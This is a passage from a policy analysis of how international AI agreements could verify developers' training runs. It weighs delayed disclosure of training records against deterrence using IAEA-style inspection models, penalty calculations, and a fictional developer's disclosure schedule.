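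The International Atomic Energy Agency can accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity, because a state without secret factories would need longer to make a bomb. An AI inspector who was confident that a state had no undeclared data centers might also be able to wait longer.

The IAEA's inspection goal has two parts, speed and quantity. The quantity part requires inspectors to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a bomb's worth of material over an accounting period, usually a year. FDD (2017), an American think tank, notes that the agency emphasizes quantity more in practice. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described wide disagreement about how much timeliness inspectors needed. Many member states had come to care more about assurance that nobody had diverted material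 than about deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. A late AI audit could provide that kind of assurance. If it showed that last year's training runs were within the rules, a rival would have more reason to stay in the agreement, even though the audit came too late to stop a violation.

To deter violations, an AI agreement needs its own equivalent of conversion time. This is the time a violator takes to reach the point of no return, when others can no longer undo its advantage. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines detection time in a way that fits AI better, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a state's path to a weapon. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter deadline than the point of no return, calling for inspectors to detect a violation before the state gains any meaningful unauthorized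 advantage.

### Surprise inspections

Diamond's *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982) studies how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should time them when the loss grows the longer a violation goes undetected. The inspector chooses the dates at random, in a way that minimizes the expected loss against the cleverest violator.

The simplest case is one inspection during the year and a guaranteed check at the end. If everyone knows the inspection will be at midyear, a violator can start on January 1 or just after the inspection and go undetected for six months. The inspector does better by drawing the date at random from the first 63% of the year, with later dates more likely. The right probability density is 1/(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the year that has passed. A violator who starts at any time in that part of the year then goes undetected for an average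 of 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months. Anyone who starts later has less than 4.4 months until the final check.

This advantage disappears if the violator can see the inspection happen and react at once. It could toss a coin to decide whether to start immediately or wait until the inspectors leave. If they come after t months, the violation goes undetected for t months in the first case and 12 − t in the second, which averages six months whatever date they choose. A developer knows when an inspector asks it to open a record, so one random opening a year would be a weak deterrent if the developer could start cheating straight afterwards. The inspector could instead make an opening equally likely every month, regardless of when the last one was, so that the developer would never know it was safe.

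Inspections can also miss violations. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extended Diamond's single-inspection game to cover this. If the inspection in the fixed-date example misses one violation in five, the best date moves from six months to 5.3, and the violator can expect 6.7 months undetected.

In these games, the inspector loses only by detecting a violation late. In AI verification, opening a training record early also harms the developer, because the developer's methods are still worth copying.

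### A window for disclosure

The conflict between secrecy and deterrence fits into a small model. It is illustrative, and all its times start at the end of the training run. Let H be the half-life of the secrets and r the share of their value that the owner is willing to have left when it discloses them. Let P be the point of no return and A the time that the audit and the response take together. The disclosure delay D has to satisfy

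H × log₂(1/r) ≤ D ≤ P − A

Suppose the training details lose half their value every four months, and their owner will accept disclosure when 25% of the value remains. The value has to halve twice, so the delay must be at least eight months. If the point of no return is at 12 months, and audit and response take three months, the delay can be at most nine months. The parties could agree on any delay between eight and nine months.

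The window is only one month long, and small changes to the assumptions would close it, such as a half-life of more than 4.5 months. It would also close if the owner waited until 10% of the value was left, which takes more than 13 months. The long-lived secrets in the earlier decay model had a half-life of ten months and would need a delay of 20 months. The model therefore works only for records that contain few long-lived secrets.

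A violator may also start to benefit before its training run ends, because it can use a saved state of the unfinished model. If this brought the point of no return forward by two months, the longest workable delay would be seven months, which is too short to protect the secrets.

Faster AI progress shortens both the time that secrets need protection and the time to the point of no return, but it does not automatically shorten an audit or a diplomatic response. If AI moves twice as fast, the secrets need only four months of protection, but the point of no return comes at six months. Audit and response still take three months, so disclosure can be delayed by at most three months, which is too short to protect the secrets.

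| Pace of AI | Shortest delay that protects the secrets | Longest delay that still deters | Does any delay work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original pace | 16 months | 21 months | Yes |
| Original pace | 8 months | 9 months | Yes |
| One-third faster | 6 months | 6 months | Only exactly 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 4 months | 3 months | No |
| Four times as fast | 2 months | 0 months | No |

Audit and response have to fit between the end of secrecy and the point of no return. That gap is four months at the original pace of AI progress and 4/s months at s times that pace. If progress is one-third faster, the gap shrinks to three months, and audit and response take up all of it.

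The first row is encouraging for a treaty meant to slow AI down only if a violator slows down too. If everyone else halves their pace and one state secretly continues at the old one, other developers take longer to rediscover or improve on each method, so the methods need to stay secret for 16 months. The violator still reaches the point of no return within 12 months. An agreement that succeeded in slowing AI could therefore make delayed disclosure unworkable, unless inspectors had other ways to detect a violator quickly.

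### How large the penalty must be

A violator might accept a late discovery if the penalty is small. Let p be the probability that an audit detects the violation, G what the violator has gained by then and F the penalty. Let U be the gain if nobody ever finds out. If following the rules is worth zero, cheating does not pay when

p(G − F) + (1 − p)U ≤ 0

which means that the penalty must be at least

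F = G + U(1 − p)/p

Suppose a violator gains one unit a month until inspectors catch it, and 24 units in total if they never do. An audit would end at month 3 if the developer disclosed everything immediately, and at month 11 if disclosure were delayed by eight months. With a detection probability of 0.8, the penalty must be at least 9 units to deter the violation if inspectors catch it at month 3, and at least 17 if they catch it at month 11. Each extra month of delay adds one unit to the minimum penalty.

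An audit's chance of detecting a violation can matter more than its timing. The IAEA plans some checks for a "high" detection probability of 90% and others for a "low" one of 20%, and the table includes both.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed at month 3 | Penalty needed at month 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99 | 107 |
| 50% | 27 | 35 |
| 80% | 9 | 17 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 13.7 |

An audit that finds 90% of violations after 11 months can deter them with about half the penalty required for one that finds 50% after three months. On this evidence, the parties should accept some delay if it lets inspectors see the real code and data, provided they can still impose the penalty afterward.

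Honest states also face the risk of false alarms. The agency usually keeps that risk to 5% or less in its statistical tests. If an audit wrongly accused 5% of honest developers, states that followed the rules would also expect some loss, so the penalties needed to deter cheating would rise from 9 and 17 units to 9.6 and 18.1. An honest state would then lose an average of 0.9 units in each of the later audits, almost as much as a violator gains in a month.

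The calculations also assume that the gain is the same every month. If each month's gain were 10% larger than the last, and an undetected violation still produced gains for 24 months, the penalties would have to be about 25 units at month 3 and 41 at month 11. The delay would add about 15 units instead of 8.

Other states may not be able to impose such penalties for long. They could restrict the violator's trade, abandon their own restraint or demand that the violator surrender chips, but these threats become less effective as the violator grows stronger. Suppose the largest penalty they can impose starts at 30 units and falls by one each month. With a detection probability of 0.8, the penalty needed to deter a violation starts at 6 units and rises by one each month, so the two meet at 18 units in month 12. After that, a violator would profit on average even though it might get caught, which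 is another way to understand the point of no return.

### When a violation becomes irreversible

The model's 12-month figure is invented, and nobody has measured a point of no return for AI. That point will vary with the violation, so a single delay for every rule would be too long for some and needlessly short for others.

How long verification can wait depends partly on how far a training run exceeds the computation limit. The run in the earlier example, 8% over the limit, would give the violator about two weeks of average progress if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. A lead that small is hardly worth a crisis, so an inspector could take months to find the violation and still deter it. A run at ten times the limit would give the violator 15 months of progress, but it would also use about 290,000 chips for 100 days. Power readings and chip counts could reveal such a run before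 it finished.

A violator could also exceed the limit slightly on many training runs. The IAEA calls the nuclear version of this protracted diversion, in which a state takes small amounts of material that add up to a bomb's worth over an accounting period. Inspectors look for it by balancing the accounts for the whole period. An AI inspectorate could add up all the unexplained chip-hours in a year, and a delay of some months would do little to weaken that check.

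A skipped safety test is different because the harm could come on the first day of public use, or earlier if the developer's own staff use the model. The developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published. Inspectors therefore need the test results before release. Opening the record later could still show that the developer had falsified the results, and that prospect might make it more careful.

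Military use may also begin soon after training, since a government could deploy a secret model without waiting for a public release. The advantage would not immediately be permanent, because a rival can change its defenses. It becomes irreversible if the model helps win a war or produces a weapon design that works without the model. The parties to a treaty can't know in advance when either will happen, so they would have to choose a cautious date.

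AI-driven AI research is the hardest case, because the gain from a violation can make further gains come faster. Some evidence about the size of this effect comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic, summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

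If a state secretly did AI research at twice its normal pace for 11 months, it would gain 11 extra months of progress. That is more than the average seven-month gap between Chinese and American models. If inspectors stopped it after three months, it would gain only three extra months.

The difference grows if the acceleration compounds. Suppose the pace starts at twice the normal one and then doubles every six months. The violator would be about four months ahead after three months, and about 33 months ahead after 11. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if acceleration compounds, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. On that view, a disclosure delay of eight months would take up most of the time left to respond.

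In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is less sure that the acceleration will run away. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The recent doubling is strong evidence for the first step. It also counts against the view that a shortage of computation already stops extra work from helping. But a shortage could still appear later, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some methods may only work at scales that a developer has not reached. If that happens, the point of no return would be further away.

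Research also has no obvious end from which to count a disclosure delay. A laboratory can run thousands of small experiments without finishing a frontier training run, so a delay tied to the end of a run might never start. For a rule on automated research, the parties would have to count the delay from fixed dates, such as the end of each month, and commit to records of what the chips were doing.

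### How fast is AI moving?

The window closes when AI moves a third faster, so it matters whether progress has already sped up. The most dramatic evidence is in the loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

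There are good reasons not to assume that AI as a whole moves seven times as fast. If it did, the point of no return in the model would come after 1.7 months, and a three-month audit could not finish in time even if it began on the day the run ended.

Loss measures only pretraining, as Kaplan points out, and most of the improvement in OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025 came from later training. The slow part of the curve therefore makes earlier progress look smaller than it was. Techkoll also reports that neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's index has a similar break in early 2026. In a December 5 research note, three METR researchers suggested a possible reason. Models may differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem, and using it better can raise test scores without changing loss much.

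The sudden drop could also be a recovery from earlier failures. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming together. If so, the company used up a backlog of ideas and computation in a few months, and the pace might not last. The timing is plausible, since gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six months, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four.

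The measurement is also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though it expresses doubt about this. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is some evidence that the acceleration is real but less general than OpenAI's figures suggest.

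There is better evidence for a doubling. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Together with METR's estimate for Anthropic, these figures suggest that the pace of AI progress can double within a few years, and even a 40% increase would close the window in the example.

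The model's inputs may already reflect part of this acceleration, because most measurements of how fast followers catch up come from 2025 and 2026. The parties to an agreement would have to remeasure the pace periodically, and they would need to know who was speeding up. If only the violator moved twice as fast, its rivals would still need their secrets protected for eight months, but a delay of more than three months would run past the point of no return.

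### Checking early and disclosing late

The obvious way to make verification early enough to deter violations is to let a confidential inspector see the evidence at once while the rival state waits. The inspector might work inside a trusted facility of the kind Harack and colleagues propose, or check only records that reveal little, such as chip counts. The eight-month delay would then postpone the rival's access but not the first audit.

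To see how much this helps, suppose the confidential check catches 60% of violations by month 3, and the later audit of the full record catches half of the rest by month 11. The total detection probability is still 80%, but most violators lose their gains earlier. The penalty needed is

(0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 11 + 0.2 × 24) / 0.8 = 11 units

compared with 17 for the late audit alone. A weaker confidential check that caught only 30% would still reduce the penalty to 14, if the later audit found enough of the remaining violations to keep the total at 80%.

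The arrangement is also more robust to faster AI progress. At twice the pace, the confidential check would finish at month 3 and the point of no return would come at month 6, leaving time for a fuller response. The rival would receive the record at month 4 and finish its own audit at month 7. That would be too late to stop a violation, but the audit could expose inspectors who had missed or concealed it, and they would know this from the start.

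Some early evidence requires no access to a developer's methods. Wasil and colleagues list customs records and financial transactions, in addition to satellite images, power readings and whistleblowers. They warn that energy measurements may reveal only large violations, and that a state can hide a data center underground or inside a power plant. Whistleblowers could report smaller violations. The American program for reporting securities fraud pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million. A secretive government could stop employees from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person.

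Nuclear inspection already combines fast and slow checks. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws conclusions about each state roughly once a year, but states can volunteer information monthly or quarterly so that inspectors can follow up sooner. The agency's database of public information collects new material twice a day. AI developers could likewise report summaries of their computation each month and disclose the code and data later. Voluntary reports would not deter a state that left out its violations, so an agreement would have to make the reports compulsory and check them against independent readings.

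The main weakness of early confidential checks is that the rival has to trust the inspectorate's verdict during the months when it could still act. If it does not, it may begin its own secret program as insurance, and the agreement could fail before anyone opens a record.

### Random early openings

The parties might instead choose a few records at random after each training run and open them immediately. A developer would not know beforehand whether its record would be chosen. If each record has a one-in-five chance of being opened immediately and the rest are opened after eight months, the penalty needed to deter a violation falls from 17 to 15.4 units.

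That is a small gain for the extra exposure. An immediate opening exposes the full value of the developer's secrets, compared with 25% after eight months, so the average exposure rises from 25% to 40%. If the developer kept the average at 25%, the remaining records would have to stay closed for 16 months, until only 6.25% of their value was left. An audit of those records would end at month 19, and the penalty needed would rise to 21.8 units, so the lottery would make deterrence harder.

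Opening even a small part of a record can still expose valuable secrets. To repeat one hour of training, an inspector needs the training code, which may describe most of the recipe. Random openings are better suited to records that reveal little about training methods, such as which jobs particular chips ran in a particular hour. An inspector could request some of those records every month, which would deter falsification of chip records without revealing the more valuable secrets.

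### Shorter audits

Shorter audits help with every kind of secret. At twice the original pace, a four-month delay would work if audit and response took two months instead of three. At four times the pace, they would have to take one month.

Even three months may be too short to investigate a violation and respond. Lorica reports that METR's small team spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic had agreed to the work, and the team did not have to prove that anyone was lying. An audit of the same length would leave only about two weeks of the three months for a response. The investigation at OpenAI took six days but was far narrower.

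More chips would speed up the technical part. Using 4,000 instead of 1,000 would cut the time needed to repeat the 40 segments in the earlier example from nearly seven weeks to less than two. If the inspectors also prepared during the disclosure delay, the audit could start on the day the records opened.

The response time is harder to shorten, because governments may argue for months about what a failed audit means. They could agree in advance on penalties for certain findings, but an automatic penalty would punish an honest state after a false alarm. A temporary shutdown of the disputed data center would be easier to reverse. The parties could require one within days of a failed audit or a refusal to open records, and decide on larger penalties after the developer has responded to the evidence.

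## What would a workable disclosure schedule look like, and who would accept it?

A workable schedule would open different parts of a training record at different times, because no single delay suits all of them. The illustrative schedule below reuses the invented figures from the deterrence model, in which most secrets lose half their value every four months and a violator passes the point of no return 12 months after training ends. A few long-lived secrets take ten months to lose half their value.

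### One training run

Larkfield, a fictional developer in the state that leads in AI, trains a model with 400 billion weights from January 1 to April 10, 2030. It reports using 40 trillion tokens, which puts the run at 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the sample limit of 10²⁶.

| Date | What opens | Who sees it | What would change the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to April 10, 2030 | Hourly commitments and monthly computation totals | Both states | Nothing |
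| By June 1, 2030 | Results of automated checks | Both states, as pass or fail | Earlier if staff want to use the model sooner, later if a result is unclear |
| December 10, 2030 | Model size, token count, most of the code, and data for chosen segments | Inspectors, including the rival's experts | Earlier after a failed check or if AI speeds up, later by one month at most |
| December 10, 2031 | Up to five methods that Larkfield kept sealed | The same inspectors | Earlier if someone publishes the method, later if a weapon still relies on it |
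| December 10, 2031 | Audit reports and the main figures | The public | Later if a dispute is unresolved |
| Never | Weights, filters for dangerous data, site security, the internals of weapons | Automated checks only | A review finds that the reason for secrecy has ended |

Larkfield can't delay the commitments, because it could forge any record it had not yet committed to. The computation totals reveal little about methods, and developers have published similar figures within days. Before the run, Larkfield also registers its chips and commits to its code, data and starting model. In a similar proposal to the US government, Anthropic (2023) suggested a confidential registry in which developers would give their home government a model's specifications, computing infrastructure and expected completion date before training began.

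When training ends, a facility that both states trust repeats 40 one-hour segments of the training run, searches the data for banned material and tests the model's safety. With 1,000 chips, the repeats finish on May 26, and Larkfield releases the model on June 1. If Larkfield's researchers want to use the model in April, the safety tests have to be done before they start, because the model could cause harm from inside the company.

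The records would open in December, when ordinary secrets have lost three-quarters of their value. Two months of auditing and one month for a response would end on March 10, 2031, a month before it becomes too late to reverse a violation, so Larkfield could get at most one extra month to find lost files. The parties would also remeasure the pace of AI twice a year. If it had doubled, the records would open in August instead, and the audit could expose a violation but would come too late to reverse it.

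Larkfield can keep up to five methods sealed for another year, by which time even long-lived secrets have lost three-quarters of their value. Without that limit, it would have a strong incentive to call its whole recipe long-lived. The facility can still run the sealed code when it repeats a segment, and it can also use records that people will never be allowed to see.

Suppose the automated checks pass the run in May, but in December an inspector notices that the code trained on every tenth batch of data twice. Larkfield's log counted each batch once. The run actually used 44 trillion tokens and 1.056 × 10²⁶ operations, 5.6% over the limit. Rerunning segments of the training reproduced the right weights because the facility ran the same code, but the checking program took its token count from the log. Counting chip-hours didn't reveal the error either, because Larkfield's chips just looked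 about 9% less efficient than they were.

The excess equals about 11 days of average progress, so the parties might only deduct it from Larkfield's next run. More importantly, they can correct the program and rerun it on every other developer's stored records.

### The case for letting a few inspectors in at once

A small inspectorate with immediate access would find many violations sooner than this schedule. It could question engineers while they still remembered the run and would not need a special data center. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*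 by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026).

The difficulty is agreeing on who the inspectors should be. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some American evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic also pays the firm it chose as its first embedded evaluator, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. If Americans disagree about which American evaluators to trust, a rival government is unlikely to accept those evaluators' word on whether an American company has complied with a treaty.

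Later disclosure would let the rival check that assurance. It could also help the public, who often get a verdict without the evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a private version of the same report said the factor plausibly exceeded two. People learned of the difference because METR had read both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

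Anthropic could redact METR's findings, but METR kept the right to say that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A disclosure schedule could set a release date for each item in such a table. Outsiders would then eventually learn whether the evidence supported the conclusions, and evaluators would know from the start that someone would check.

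Auditors can also build trust without such disclosure. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details should often stay confidential, and that independent auditors can publish conclusions people rely on, as they do in other industries. That is a good argument against publishing Larkfield's code, which the schedule doesn't do. It is a weaker reason for a rival state to accept an auditor's word indefinitely.

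### If no person ever saw the records

An automated check that never revealed anything to people would suit developers best. A trial in August 2026 came close to this for testing finished models. The auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see, while the system hid Google's assets from AVERI. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which describes the trial, notes that both sides still had to trust a chain that included Google. The trial did not check how Google had trained the model.

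In a treaty, too, it matters that each side can keep some information from the other. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators have secrets of their own, such as test questions. If Larkfield knew in advance how the facility would search for banned data, it could reword the data so that the search would miss it.

Delayed disclosure adds least when the automated check is already very reliable. In the earlier penalty example, a violator gains one unit a month until inspectors catch it, and 24 if they never do. An automated check that catches 80% of violations by month 3 requires a penalty of 9 units. If people reading the disclosed records catch half of the rest by month 11, the required penalty falls to 6.6 units. But if the automated check catches 99%, human readers reduce the required penalty only from 3.24 units to 3.16, which would hardly justify opening the records.

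Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. A single flaw in a checking program could affect every run it examined, as in the Larkfield example, so a long list of passes is weaker evidence than it looks. Having people read old records is one of the few ways to find such a flaw.

Delaying disclosure can also make verification technically easier. Developers can already commit to records with ordinary hashes, but experts disagree about whether hardware for more private checks is possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for such hardware ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It suggests starting with cryptographic audit trails or developers' own reports.

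A facility would also need to protect most records for only eight months instead of indefinitely. That helps against slow attacks, but not against a state that can break in during the first week.

### What companies and researchers have said

Verification researchers treat secrecy as both a political and a technical problem. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, this conflict is sharpest where basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal strategically sensitive information.

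Companies have said more about publication than about access. In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies were worried about their trade secrets.

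The companies also worried that evaluators working inside them would take information to rivals. One source said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

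*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the companies' differing accounts of their positions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. One source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

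AI companies have already taken part in outside risk reviews without full control over what was published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. Later that year, Anthropic could not veto METR's risk analysis but could still remove confidential evidence.

These statements suggest that companies will let a few outsiders see current secrets if the companies can control what information gets out. Redactions that expire on a set date might therefore be easier to negotiate than immediate publication. But none of the statements concerns showing records to a rival state, which a company could easily refuse even if it gave a few outsiders controlled access.

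### The leading state

The leader gives up more than the follower when their records are disclosed. Suppose the follower's models are seven months behind, but its methods are 14 months behind because it relies on distillation. By the earlier formula, Larkfield's eight-month-old recipe would cut the follower's computing needs by a factor of about 2.4. The follower's record would not reduce the leader's computing needs unless a chip shortage had forced the follower to invent something useful.

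Official and company statements suggest the United States would care about this. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the previous administration had not acted decisively enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI" (Chhabra, 2025), a view many in Washington share. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. A government that restricts who may use a model would presumably be even less willing to show foreigners how to build one.

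The leader would therefore accept the schedule only if it valued the follower's restraint more than the part of its lead it gave up. It might ask for a longer delay on its own records. With a 14-month delay, the recipe would save this follower nothing, but the audit would come after the point of no return.

### The following state

A follower may doubt that the leader's records will ever be opened. The follower also has to make its main concession first, because monthly computation totals and chip registers would reveal how much computing power it has, and perhaps how many chips it obtained despite export controls. The leader's most valuable methods would stay secret for another eight months, or 20 if they were sealed.

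Politics would add to these doubts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares proposals from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of whom want the United States to set the terms. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, wants a US-led international forum like the IAEA. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's proposals. Neither source discusses delayed disclosure, but a reader who suspects that American safety proposals serve American interests would probably distrust this schedule too.

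To build confidence, each state could open an old record on the day they sign. These records would prove little about compliance, because they would date from before the developers made any commitments. But the exchange would show whether each government could get a company to hand over its files.

### The company and the military

Larkfield would lose some of its secrets, while most of the benefit of the treaty would go to its government. Larkfield would also worry that an inspector could later work for a domestic competitor. Reuters notes that AI companies may soon sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars, and investors might object to a fixed date for disclosing the recipe. The government could compensate Larkfield, ban inspectors from joining Larkfield's competitors for some years and require those competitors to open their records too.

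Support for verification in general is easier to find. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies backed that month's call. But asking for tools does not commit anyone to opening records, and employees don't decide what their companies disclose.

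Armed forces and intelligence agencies would be harder to persuade. CFR mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations. If the agency used Larkfield's model for such operations, it would be very unlikely to let a rival's experts read the training record in December. It would want an exemption and the power to decide which models qualified.

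A general military exemption would let a state hide any forbidden run by classifying it. The parties could instead let exempt data centers keep their work secret but limit their total computation. If that total stayed below 10²⁶ operations a year, no exempt run completed within the year could break the sample limit. At the rate assumed throughout, this would allow only about 8,000 chips running all year. A large military would probably want far more, because it needs chips to use its models as well as train them.

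### When the date arrives and the answer is no

The leading state might refuse to open Larkfield's record on December 10. By then it would have seen eight months of the follower's chip reports, and its methods might be worth more than it expected when it signed. Commitments would prevent it from changing the record, but not from withholding it.

Access that depends on goodwill can end without much warning. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had worked with the institute before. Sources told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the British government. A treaty would make such a refusal a breach, but there would still need to be a remedy for it.

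Reciprocal opening is the simplest remedy. If one side refuses, the other stops opening its own records. Suppose both sides open records every month, each gains b a month from the agreement, and each opening costs c. Let q be the chance that the agreement will last another month if both sides comply. A party that refuses enjoys this month's benefit without paying the cost, but loses everything afterwards. It does better to open its records if

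c ≤ q × b

If another month of the agreement is worth 10 units to a party, and the party thinks the agreement has a 95% chance of lasting that long, it should open its records if it would lose no more than 9.5 units by doing so. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, it should refuse if it would lose more than 5. A leader that would lose 6 units would comply in the first case and refuse in the second, so doubts about whether the agreement will last could help to end it.

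OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged loss figures, but Kaplan had little to lose by answering, and either company could have stopped there. Reciprocity is weaker between a leader and a follower because the leader has less interest in the follower's records, so the leader's benefit has to come mainly from the follower's restraint. Opening records in small steps would help, since a party would gain less from refusing any single step.

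Third-party custody goes further, because it allows disclosure without the refusing party's help. Suppose Larkfield left an encrypted copy of its record in a neutral country, under the earlier arrangement in which any three of five trustees can open it. If each state named two trustees and the neutral country named one, neither state could open the record alone, but either could open it with the neutral trustee if the other refused. The facility would have to decrypt the copy during the confidential checks and compare it with Larkfield's commitments, because Larkfield could otherwise deposit meaningless data.

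This is probably the strongest remedy, but it gives a lot of power to the neutral trustee, whom either state might threaten or bribe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says it is hard to find a third party everyone trusts. A store of many developers' recipes would also be an attractive target for spies, so the trustees should keep the key far from the encrypted files. Sealed methods would need their own key, because otherwise opening the files in December 2030 would expose them a year early.

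The penalty for refusing to disclose has to be larger than the value of what the refusing party keeps secret. In the earlier example, a late audit needed a penalty of 17 units to deter cheating. If Larkfield's methods were still worth 20 units to its government in December, the government might accept the penalty and keep them secret even though the run was lawful. The follower could not distinguish this refusal from one meant to hide a violation, and would have to treat both the same way. The follower might also be too weak to impose a penalty that large.

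A state can avoid penalties for refusing disclosure by leaving the treaty first. To prevent this, the notice period for withdrawal should be longer than the main disclosure delay. With nine months' notice and an eight-month delay, inspectors could see the main records of every run that ended before the state gave notice. A third party would need to hold the methods that are sealed until month 20, and the records of runs that ended in the last eight months before withdrawal would stay closed. The other state would have the nine-month notice period to prepare for those runs.
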